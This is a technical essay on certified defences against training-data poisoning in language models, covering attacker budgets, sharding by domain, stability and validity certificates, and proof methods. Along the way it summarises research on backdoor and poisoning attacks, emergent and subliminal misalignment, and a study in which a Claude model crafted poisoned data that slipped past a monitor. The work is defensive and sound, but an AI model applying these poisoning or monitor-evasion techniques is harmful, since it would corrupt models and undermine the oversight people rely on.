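The same problem arises with text. Suppose a developer splits a corpus into 501 shards by hashing each page's text, trains a model on each shard, and certifies an answer against changes to up to 250 pages. Someone then buys an expired domain with 5,000 pages in the corpus. The hash puts about ten of those pages in each shard, so the new owner can alter the training data of practically every model. The certificate remains correct, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can change 5,000 pages.

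Some sources don't have a fixed number of documents. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a feed that generates new text and code with deliberate errors at every request. Among 2,000 documents collected from it, each error that the annotators confirmed appeared exactly once. A crawler that returns often enough can collect any number of different poisoned documents from this one source.

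The developer could instead hash the domain name rather than the page's text. All 5,000 pages then go to one shard and can change only one vote. The formula stays the same, except that k is now the number of domains rather than pages. The proof still holds because a page's domain does not depend on any other page. Similarly, for preference data, the developer could hash the annotator's identity, so that one dishonest annotator can change only one vote.

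A drawback of sharding by source is that the shards differ enormously in size, because domains do. All of Wikipedia, for example, goes to a single model. If most of the web's text about a subject is on one site, only one model is trained on that text, and the other 500 models' votes on the subject are little better than guesses.

Sharding by source also does little against attackers who spread their poison across many sites. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' estimate comments on about 190,000 pages belonging to other people, and so reaches as many shards as those pages have domains. Sharding works better for Wikipedia, where it would confine an attacker's edits to one vote, apart from copies of the articles on other sites. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker can predict when the official snapshot will copy an article and edit it just beforehand, so that moderators revert the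 edit too late. They estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

### What one change can do

The threat model must also state what the attacker can do to an item. Under free substitution, the attacker can replace it with anything. Someone who buys an expired image domain can replace only the images, not their captions. An annotator may be able to flip labels but not rewrite the responses, and a commenter can add text to a page but not delete any.

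A certificate against free substitution covers all these weaker attackers, but a certificate against a weaker attacker does not cover stronger ones. For example, a large radius against label flips gives no protection from someone who can insert new pairs. Limits on the size of an edit are also less meaningful for text than for images, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a small change to every pixel leaves a picture of a cat looking like a cat.

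Levine and Feizi count a replacement as two changes, a removal and an insertion, as does *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Other researchers count it as one, so their budget of 250 replacements equals 500 changes under the first convention. If only replacements are allowed, the dataset's size can't change, which rules out plain insertion, the method most attackers on the web use.

For a voting certificate, the counting convention matters less than the number of shards a change can affect. If the developer assigns items to shards by hashing the whole item, rewriting a document may move it to another shard, which can change two votes. Hashing only something the attacker cannot alter, such as a page's address, keeps the rewritten document in the same shard, so only one vote can change. A developer who expects label flips should therefore hash the prompt and responses but not the label.

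### How many documents an attack needs

The proof works for any budget, so the choice of budget has to rest on evidence about attackers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

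Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers counted it as a success if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, increased by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

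Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

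Tan, Huang and Li (2025) later found a similar result for fine-tuning in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They paired harmful requests containing a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure". About 50 such examples were enough to make the fine-tuned models answer "Sure" nearly every time the trigger appeared. That number barely changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, or between models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

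The figure of 250 still cannot be assumed to hold for other attacks or training procedures. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. Their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Hu and colleagues planted a harder behaviour using ten times as many documents, and after post-training the model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. But a better-designed attack might need fewer than 250 documents.

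### A fixed number against a fixed share

Certifying k = 250 by voting requires the winner to lead by at least 2 × 250 + 1 = 501 votes, so it takes at least 501 shards. Splitting the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment into 501 shards leaves about 519 million tokens per shard. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original. With 501 shards, the vote must also be unanimous. With 1,001 shards, the winner needs 751 votes, but each model trains on about half as much text.

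This becomes easier as corpora grow if the budget stays at 250 documents. The table repeats the calculation for Olmo 3's corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, first with the same number of documents and then with the same share of tokens.

| Corpus | Budget | Shards needed | Tokens per shard | Suitable model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | 501 | 519 million | 26 million |
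| 5.9 trillion tokens | 250 documents | 501 | 11.8 billion | 589 million |
| 5.9 trillion tokens | 0.00016% (about 5,670 documents) | about 11,350 | 520 million | 26 million |

With N documents and a fixed budget k, each shard gets N/(2k + 1) documents, which grows in proportion to N. If the budget is instead a share ε of the corpus, then k = εN, and each shard gets N/(2εN + 1) documents, which is always less than 1/(2ε). For a share of 0.1%, which Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used in their main experiments, no shard can hold more than 500 documents, however large the corpus, and that is too few to train a useful language model from scratch.

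The experiments measure how many documents an attack needs, but a certificate has to cover as many as the attacker can place. For some attackers that number grows with the corpus, so their budget should not be a fixed number. The same $60 would have bought 0.01% of either LAION-400M or the larger COYO-700M, which is about 40,800 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. A fixed number suits an attacker who has to spend time or money on each document, such as a contractor who writes demonstrations by hand.

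The choice of budget also depends on the type of failure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured general damage rather than backdoors, using the increase in a model's perplexity on clean text. The increase followed a power law in the poisoned share of the data, with an exponent that depended on model size and how long training had run, so a share is the natural budget for this kind of damage.

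An ensemble trained on 501 shards would probably withstand more poison than this calculation suggests. A content hash would spread 250 poisoned documents across the shards, about one for every two, whereas even 100 in a single corpus were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. If each small model also needed more than 100, an attacker would need over 25,000 documents to change the 251 votes that overturn a unanimous result. However, Souly and colleagues tested no model as small as 26 million parameters, and the failure of the attacks they tried does not prove that better ones would fail.

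### More clean data, more harm

A developer cannot safely treat the result of testing a heavily poisoned dataset as an upper limit, because a poison's effect can increase as its share of the data falls. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers for users named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael.

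The poisoned share had fallen from 100% to under 5%. Extra training did not explain the result, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. In datasets fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was 0% with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison and 0% with 100% poison.

The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training ties the German to the task, the more prominent feature. Clean lists contain the same task without German, so only the name then predicts the German.

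The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor appeared only when there were about 500 or more poisoned ones. The experiments also cover only small models, mostly fine-tuned by adjusting a small set of added weights.

This finding doesn't invalidate voting certificates, because they hold however harm varies with the amount of poison. A budget of k also covers every smaller number of changes, and any harmless-looking examples the attacker inserts to activate the poison count toward k. But the certificate applies only to one dataset, so a developer who later adds clean data has to retrain the affected models and count the votes again.

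### Minimum attacks in preference training

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) try to directly calculate the smallest successful attack on preference training. The attacker is an annotator who can flip labels but cannot change prompts or responses, and who wants the developer's reward model to match a chosen target. In the basic version, the reward is a weighted sum of n fixed features of a response, and training sets the weights.

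Labels may far outnumber features, so many different sets of flips produce the same reward model. Suppose two pairs offer the same choice between a long and a short answer, and annotators preferred the long one in the first pair and the short one in the second. Flipping both labels still leaves one vote for each, so an attack that includes both flips would have the same effect without them.

The general calculation starts from any attack that reaches the target. Let δ list its change to each label, and let Pδ be the part of that change that affects the reward model. (P is a projection onto the patterns of labels that the features can express.) If the cost is the total amount of label change, the cheapest equivalent attack costs at least

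(sum of the squares of the entries of Pδ) ÷ (largest entry of Pδ, ignoring sign).

It never requires a larger total change than the original attack. If the projected labels are still valid, that total is at most the sum of the sizes of the entries of Pδ. On synthetic data, these lower and upper figures differed by a factor of about three or four.

The lower bound resembles a certificate, since an attacker with a smaller budget cannot produce that reward model. But it rules out only that exact reward model, and a slightly different one might do the same harm with fewer flips. The theory also assumes that the attacker can adjust label probabilities continuously and that training finds the exact optimum. If the developer trains the features too, the lower bound can be much smaller.

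Kusaka and colleagues also used the method to trim an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. It removed 8% to 13% of the flips on a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and 20% to 30% on one of 160,800. The trimmed attack was sometimes weaker. On the larger dataset, the original attack lengthened one model's answers by 55%, while the trimmed attack lengthened them by only 27%.

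*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that installing a backdoor requires poisoning 0.5% of the preference data under DPO and at least 4% under PPO. These figures are not directly comparable, because the PPO figure comes from earlier work by Rando and Tramèr and the DPO figure depends on choosing the pairs carefully. The attacker first trains a clean copy of the model, scores every pair by how strongly that copy favours the preferred response, and poisons the pairs with the highest scores.

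With random pairs, DPO was about as hard to poison as PPO. After five passes through the data, a poisoned Llama 2 model gave answers that GPT-4 rated 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness when the attacker chose 0.5% of pairs by score, 3.43 when the attacker chose 4% at random, and 2.26 when the attacker chose 0.5% at random. Most of the eightfold difference between 0.5% and 4% therefore comes from the attacker's knowledge of which pairs to choose. The best pairs varied by model, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested. A certificate has to assume that the attacker chooses the best pairs in any case.

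The dataset had 42,537 pairs, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs. Certifying against 212 changes takes at least 425 shards of 100 pairs each. But the attack changes the prompt as well as the label, so if a hash of the whole pair determines its shard, the attack counts as 424 insertions and removals. Certifying against that many takes 849 shards of 50 pairs each.

### A proposed limit on any defence

Better methods of proof might need fewer shards, but there may be a limit to what any of them can achieve. Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed one in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives the right label with at least a fixed probability. They conjectured that an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce any learner trained on N examples to guessing on that input, with an average of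 N/n insertions and removals, up to a constant factor.

Suppose that an input has different correct labels in two possible worlds, and that the data in those worlds differ in a fraction δ of examples. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ examples to tell which world it is in. An attacker can make one world's data look like the other's by changing about δN of the N training examples. If the task is hard because these worlds are hard to tell apart, the number of examples needed to learn it, n, is about 1/δ, and the attacker has to change about N/n examples.

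Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for a few simple classification problems. In one, the learner already knows which items belong together and only has to learn the names of ten groups. This takes on the order of ten examples, and the attacker has to change roughly a tenth of the data. In another, the learner has to memorise a million unrelated facts, and the attacker can corrupt one of them by changing about a millionth of the data. Learning an obscure fact from a language model's training data is closer to the second problem.

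If a learner needs n examples, a training set of N examples can be split into N/n shards, which is why partition and vote would come so close to this limit. Learners that need less data allow more shards. At similar accuracy, better data augmentation roughly doubled the number of changes that voting could certify on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a traffic-sign dataset.

The conjecture concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that the conjecture overstates the power of attacks meant to damage a model's overall performance, because a single set of poisoned examples may not be able to corrupt many different inputs. This objection matters for a budget meant to protect average accuracy, but much less for a backdoor with one trigger.

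No one has proved the conjecture for generated text, but it gives a rough sense of scale. If a model needs 12 billion training tokens to give acceptable answers, Olmo 3's corpus contains about 490 times that amount. Under the conjecture, any defence could then tolerate at most some constant multiple of 490 poisoned documents. Voting certifies up to about 245. The conjecture does not specify the constant, so we cannot tell from it whether a better method could cover 2,500.

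The value of n matters much more, and it falls sharply when the learner starts from a pretrained base, as Ghitu and Wicker's tool-use models did. If the conjecture is right, a base model that the developer can justify treating as unpoisoned helps more than any improvement in how the votes are counted.

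## Stating what the attacker must not achieve

The remaining part of the threat model is the attacker's goal, meaning the failure that the certificate rules out. For an image classifier, that failure is usually any change in the label, because a picture of a cat has only one right label. A question to a language model, however, has many acceptable answers. Changing "You should clean the surface" to "Clean the surface" would be harmless, but it would count as a successful attack under a certificate against any change. An equally small edit, such as changing one digit in the dose of a medicine, could kill someone.

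### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker separate the goal of preventing any change to a response from the goal of preventing only harmful changes. Their example of the first is a pair of chemical instructions. One response says to add 2.3 g of copper sulphate to a solution and heat it to 60°C, while the other has 2.2 g of copper sulphite and 59°C. The developer wants no token to change because every detail matters. Their example of the second is a pair of cleaning instructions. One response recommends bleach and water, and the other recommends bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed. The responses also begin with different words, but that difference is harmless, so the developer only needs to rule out the dangerous mixture.

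Let f_D be the model trained on dataset D, and let H be a stated set of harmful outputs. For an input x and a budget k:

- **Stability** means that f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every dataset D′ within k changes of D.
- **Validity** means that f_D′(x) is not in H for every dataset D′ within k changes of D.

Ghitu and Wicker define both properties one token at a time. Token i is stable if no dataset within the budget changes it. For validity, they take a harmful sentence, append its first i − 1 tokens to the prompt, and require that no dataset within the budget makes the model produce the sentence's token i next. The attacker therefore doesn't have to make the model produce the earlier tokens.

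If the current output is harmless, stability implies validity, because an output that cannot change cannot become harmful. Validity is usually much easier to prove. Ghitu and Wicker tested ensembles of 20 OLMo-1B models with a budget of 5 changes. On average, plain voting certified only the first 1.44 tokens of a response as stable, while the validity certificate ruled out a given harmful response for 19.34 tokens. The two averages are lengths of different texts, so their ratio means little, but a guarantee that covers one or two tokens is of little use.

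The idea of ruling out a set of outputs predates the term "validity". *Abstract Gradient Training*, co-written by Wicker and released three months earlier, aims to prove that a chosen property holds for every model that poisoned training could produce. For targeted attacks, it bounds the share of test inputs on which the output falls outside a "safe set". If H contains everything outside the safe set, this is validity. Ghitu and Wicker write that they know of no earlier formal guarantees against targeted attacks, which overlooks this objective. Their narrower contribution is a definition that suits text generated token by token, and a voting method that calculates how many changes it would take to produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

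### What validity shows when the data may be poisoned

A stability certificate is useful even if the attacker has already poisoned the data, because it shows that clean training would have given the same output. A validity certificate computed on the same data shows only that clean training would also have avoided the harmful set. That adds little, because the developer can already see whether the current output is in that set.

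Suppose 20 models vote on how to clean a worktop. Twelve recommend bleach with vinegar, which releases chlorine, and eight recommend bleach with water. An attacker caused this result by inserting three items that moved three votes from water to vinegar. On clean data, water would have won 11 to 9.

The developer's harmful set contains only the advice to mix bleach with ammonia. Three changes could give ammonia at most three votes, so the validity certificate correctly holds for a budget of 3, even though the attack has succeeded. A stability certificate for the same budget needs a lead of 7 votes, but the lead is only 4, so the developer could not issue one and would have reason to look more closely. If the harmful set had included vinegar, an ordinary output filter would have caught the bad advice without any proof.

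Validity is more informative when it covers outputs that the developer can't inspect yet. A company might certify its assistant on this month's dataset and retrain it next month on a version that outsiders have edited. If the two versions differ by no more than the budget of k changes, the certificate rules out the harmful output before the new model is trained. This holds even if this month's data aren't clean. But legitimate additions also count towards the budget, so 5,000 new examples would exceed a budget of 250 even if none were malicious.

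A trusted reference dataset has a similar use. Suppose an auditor trains a model on a carefully reviewed copy and certifies the result, while a customer downloads another copy that may differ in up to k items. If the customer follows the same training procedure, the certificate covers the customer's model even though the auditor never sees it.

The developer can also define the harmful set relative to the current output. In their tool-use experiment, Ghitu and Wicker counted every valid tool call other than the model's current one as harmful. If the model proposes a call and the certificate holds, clean training would have produced either the same call or no valid call. This is nearly a stability guarantee and is informative even on poisoned data.

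### Choosing the harmful set

| Harmful set | How to decide whether an output belongs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One phrase | Exact comparison | Every rewording |
| A list of phrases | Look-up | Rewordings that nobody listed |
| Any tool except the proposed one | Look-up in the list of tools | The right tool with wrong arguments |
| Arguments that break a stated rule | A fixed program | Harm that the rule doesn't describe |
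| Every way of giving a harmful instruction | Human or model judgement | Whatever the judge misses |

Forbidding only a single phrase is easiest to certify but also easiest to evade. Ghitu and Wicker's definition also covers the harmful sentence only when it comes directly after the prompt, so a certificate against "Mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "Good question. Mix bleach with ammonia".

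In their preference-training experiment, the harmful set for each prompt was one unsafe response from the dataset. They acknowledge that a model is unlikely to reproduce that exact response, so they gave the model its first few tokens and tested whether poisoning could make it continue. This set-up, which they call overly conservative, is conservative only about that one response and does not cover the other unsafe answers to the same prompt.

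The attacker needs only one entry on a list to succeed, so the radius for the list is the smallest radius of any entry. The developer can't list every paraphrase, but doesn't need to if the models vote on whole phrases. The proof assumes that one changed item can make a model output anything, so all phrases with no votes are equally hard to elect, and the developer can calculate one radius for all of them. Below that radius, the winner must be a phrase that already has votes, and with 20 models there are at most 20 to check by hand. This works only if the harmless votes are concentrated on a few phrases. If 20 models give 20 differently worded answers, an attacker can elect any phrase with two changes.

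Wrong tools are easier to list. Ghitu and Wicker kept the 150 most common tools in their dataset, so the list is short. Wrong arguments are harder to list, since a bank transfer can name any account and any amount, but a rule can replace the list. For example, the rule can require that the recipient be the account the user specified. No comparable rule covers an agent that writes shell commands, because there are endless ways to write a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script.

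Developers often use a language model as a judge when neither a list nor a rule is adequate. The certificate then rules out only outputs that the judge would label harmful. An attacker can aim for harmful outputs that the judge would label harmless, so the judge's average accuracy on ordinary text does not reliably predict its accuracy under attack. The judge must also be fixed in advance and always give the same label to the same text. As with any shared model, the threat model must cover the judge's training data.

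### Triggers that nobody has seen yet

As with images, a certificate for one observed input covers any trigger that input already contains. An agent's input includes every document and tool result it has read so far, so the developer has to compute a new certificate at each step.

A promise made before deployment is much stronger. It has to hold for every dataset D′ within the budget and also for every trigger t that the attacker might choose:

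f_D′(x with t added) is not in H, for every D′ and every t.

Certifying 95% of ordinary test prompts does not rule out a triggered backdoor, because the trigger may not appear in any of them. Ghitu and Wicker certify single inputs or fixed batches of inputs, and they list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

For images, *Abstract Gradient Training* handles the second "every" by limiting the trigger to a small ball around the input, which contains all images whose pixel values each differ from the original by no more than a set amount. Every image in the ball around a cat picture still shows a cat, so the safe set stays the same, and the method can bound the model's output over the whole ball at once. Even small balls are difficult to certify. On the medical images, allowing each pixel to shift by 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50% without any poisoning. A small ball also excludes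 triggers such as a bright sticker, which changes a few pixels by a lot.

Text has no equivalent of this ball. One of the triggers in Hu and colleagues' pretraining attack was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Adding that word to a path produces a normal request about a different file, rather than a slightly distorted version of the original request, so the correct response may change too.

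Limiting the number of edited tokens does not help much. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 5 million variants that differ in one token and about 12 trillion that differ in two. Many of these variants differ in meaning from the original, so a single safe set would not suit them all. A developer could restrict the claim to a stated list of triggers, such as every path in one company's code repository, but the attacker could use a trigger that is not on the list.

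Another option is to compute a stability certificate for each input as it arrives and refuse to answer if the certificate's radius is below k. The developer can then promise in advance that, for every possible input, the system will either give the answer that clean training would have given or refuse. This covers all triggers without listing any. However, the developer can't know in advance how often the system will refuse, and an attacker could plant a trigger just to cause refusals.

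### Harm that no single answer reveals

Some attacks have no single output that a developer could put in a harmful set. Graf and colleagues' poisoned comments favoured one company over another, and recommending that company is harmful only if the assistant does it too often. General loss of ability is similar, because every model makes some mistakes and a single one doesn't show that the model has become less able.

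Misalignment can also spread far beyond the subject of the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and the original model to 0%. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others offered violent advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The broad misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class.

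An attacker who wanted this outcome could supply flawed code and rely on generalisation to produce the rest. If the developer defined the harmful set as insecure programs, it would not include the violent advice. Stability has an advantage here because it rules out every change, so the developer does not have to foresee the harm.

Either property is hard to certify because the certificate may have to cover a large amount of poison. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad data, where broad misalignment appeared at a share somewhere between 25% and 75%. Even at 25%, or 1,500 examples, certifying by voting would take 3,001 shards of about two examples each.

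Such a large share might come from one supplier. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) consider a source that corrupts every example it contributes. Sharding by source would limit that source to one vote, as it does for web domains, provided there are enough suppliers to hold a vote.

#### Poison that looks innocuous

A careful reviewer can see the bad code in Betley and colleagues' experiment, but in subliminal learning a model acquires a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it generate number sequences. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

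They repeated this with a teacher that had become misaligned from training on insecure code. Even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and they kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment, the rate was about 8%. For students trained on solutions from aligned teachers, the rate stayed below 1%.

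This also happens with ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's paraphrases increased a preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in all eight new tasks it tested, including summaries of news stories.

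Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found that it requires a teacher and student with the same base model, or closely matched ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. It focuses on openly available models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier. They proved that when teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs generally moves the student towards the teacher's trait, whatever the inputs.

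Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether an attacker could deliberately search for poison that looks harmless. They asked a Claude model to produce fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned but that a monitor would not flag. The monitor resembled those Anthropic runs in production. Claude could practise against it and, with enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers intentionally made the test one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, a threat model should not assume that poisoned items look harmful, or that a filter leaves only a few of them. A learned judge of outputs could fail in the same way if an attacker can practise against it.

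Voting certificates do not depend on what an item looks like, so a list of numbers counts the same as an openly malicious instruction. But if an outside model writes data for every shard, a hidden trait in that model could affect every vote, as could any other step the shards share.

### Certifying a rate of behaviour

Researchers usually measure diffuse harms of this kind as rates. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which GPT-4o scores 1,000 sampled responses to each of 56 open-ended questions for alignment, and any response that scores below 30 counts as misaligned. A certificate could bound the rate of misaligned responses instead of ruling out particular answers.

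*Abstract Gradient Training* already does this for a model's average error. In one experiment, it bounded the error of a small network that predicted household electricity use, and the bound remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example. Such a bound is a certificate against lost capability, though this network is far simpler than a language model.

For a language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a developer can certify each question separately and count the certified answers. If 50 of the 56 answers are certified as valid for a budget k, at most 6 can become harmful, a rate of 10.7%.

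Sampled responses need a different argument, and partitioning provides a simple one. Suppose the developer trains S models on separate shards and, instead of holding a vote, picks one of them at random to write each response. Let p₁ to p_S be the probabilities that each model's response is misaligned according to a fixed judge. The overall rate R is their average. One insertion or removal changes one model, whose probability can move by at most 1, so the average moves by at most 1/S. After k changes,

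|R(D′) − R(D)| ≤ k/S.

This holds for any behaviour that a fixed rule can score and for any mix of prompts, including prompts with an unknown trigger. It is also useful on poisoned data, because the clean rate must be within k/S of the current rate. The developer can estimate the current rate only by sampling, so the final figure needs a margin for statistical error.

The bound is weak for small ensembles. With 20 models, a single change could raise the rate by 5 percentage points. With 500 models, five changes could raise it by at most 1 point, which may be acceptable for biased advice but not for a command that gives an attacker control of someone's computer. An agent that runs such a command 1% of the time has a 63% chance of running it at least once in 100 encounters with the trigger. A vote that certifies the output prevents the command in every encounter.

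Narang and colleagues also point out that averaging models' predictions dilutes an unwanted behaviour from one source but does not block it. If one model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.02, the average is 0.31. One of their rules instead takes the lower probability for each token, here 0.02, and rescales the results to add up to 1. They use the combined predictions to write new training data for a single model. Nobody has to name the harmful behaviour in advance, but the method assumes that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. Their evidence that it works is experimental, and they do not prove a limit on how often the final model behaves harmfully.

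The measured rate of misaligned answers also depends on the prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions. Betley and colleagues likewise found more misalignment when they asked for answers in a code format. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an internal feature associated with misalignment became active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the measured rate of misaligned answers was still 0%. A developer who certifies a low rate should therefore publish the prompts used to measure it, and include some that resemble the fine-tuning data.

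## Choosing a method of proof

The developer needs a method of proof that fits the data, the budget and the failure specified in the threat model. Retraining the model on every dataset an attacker could produce within the budget is seldom possible. With only 100 training examples and up to five flipped labels, it would take about 79 million runs, and an attacker who can insert any text could produce an unlimited number of datasets. Practical methods instead bound the effect of all possible datasets at once. A developer can track how far poison could move the model's weights, add noise to training so that no single item has much influence, or train several models that vote on the output, with each item used to train only a few of them.

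### Bounding the trained weights

*Abstract Gradient Training* follows training one update at a time. In ordinary training, each example in a batch has a gradient, which measures how changing each weight would change the model's error on that example. The training code averages the gradients and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The method replaces every number in this process with a range:

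1. Before training, each weight's range contains only its starting value.
2. For each example in a batch, interval arithmetic gives the lowest and highest gradient that any weights within the current ranges could produce.
3. An attacker who can replace n examples can remove n gradients and substitute any others. The training code therefore clips every gradient entry to between −κ and κ. For the highest possible sum, the developer drops the n smallest entries and adds nκ. For the lowest, the developer drops the n largest and subtracts nκ.
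4. The update shifts each weight's range and widens it.
5. After the last update, the developer computes the model's output for all weights within the ranges. If the lowest score for the predicted label is higher than the highest score for any other label, no attacker within the budget can change the prediction.

For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0.5 and train on a batch of four examples with gradients 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2, using a clipping limit of 1 and a step size of 0.1. Clean training averages the gradients to 0.1 and moves the weight to 0.49. If the attacker can replace one example, the highest average is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.4 and the lowest is (0.2 + 0 − 0.2 − 1) ÷ 4 = −0.25, so the weight ends up between 0.46 and 0.525. Gradients in the next batch depend on this weight, so even the clean examples have a range of possible gradients, and the weight's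 range keeps widening.

The ranges are wider than any real attack could make them. The calculation picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, but a real attacker has to replace the same examples for all of them. It also allows n replacements in every batch, although the certificate covers only n in the whole dataset. Larger batches and fewer passes through the data keep the ranges narrower. More layers and more possible labels widen them, which is a problem for language models because they have dozens of layers and choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

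However, the method usually adds less than twice the computation of normal training, and it produces one model rather than an ensemble. In a test with flipped labels on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it computed certificates in seconds, while partition and vote took about 20 hours to train 3,000 models. But Sosnin and colleagues, who published an earlier version of the method in 2024, found no setting in which it certified more than partition and vote did.

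### Exact answers for tiny problems

*Abstract Gradient Training* measures how much of the widening is avoidable, using 128 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. A classifier with ten weights learns to separate the half-moons in 14 updates, and the attacker can flip one label. A mixed-integer program can describe this training run exactly, using equations and yes-or-no variables that record which label the attacker flips. A solver then looks for the true minimum and maximum of each weight. The table gives the combined width of the ten ranges.

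| Method | Updates analysed together | Total width | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact program | 1 | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Linear approximation | 14 | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact program | 14 | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

Over the full run, the exact program gives ranges 22 times narrower than intervals do, but takes about 1,500 times as long. Retraining with each of the 128 labels flipped in turn confirmed that the ranges were as narrow as possible, since some flip reached each end of every range. Analysing the updates together matters as much as exactness. When the exact program handles one update at a time, it passes only the ranges to the next update, not which label the attacker flipped to produce them.

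Even exact ranges make the certificate looser than necessary, because it has to allow every combination of weights within them, including combinations that no attack produces. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by encoding the data, the training run and the test in one program. The solver searches for the poisoned dataset that causes the most test errors. As it runs, it tracks the damage done by the worst attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the answer is complete as well as sound, meaning that it certifies everything that is true. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

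The experiments used linear models with 80 to 320 training examples and a time limit of one hour. On a half-moons dataset of 100 examples, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. On the same small problems, the looser methods, including Abstract Gradient Training with intervals, certified 0% accuracy. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the datasets, which are smaller than those the looser methods had been tested on. Interval methods therefore currently need more data than exact methods can handle.

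Neither approach is close to handling a full language model. The exact program needs a yes-or-no variable for every neuron, example and update. It also cannot exactly represent cross-entropy, the error measure that language models are normally trained to reduce.

### What a fixed seed and order rule out

These proofs apply to one random seed. The developer fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the step size, and the certificate compares only training runs that share them. This does not weaken the guarantee for the model the developer trained, because the attacker is allowed to know all these choices. But retraining with a different seed requires a new certificate.

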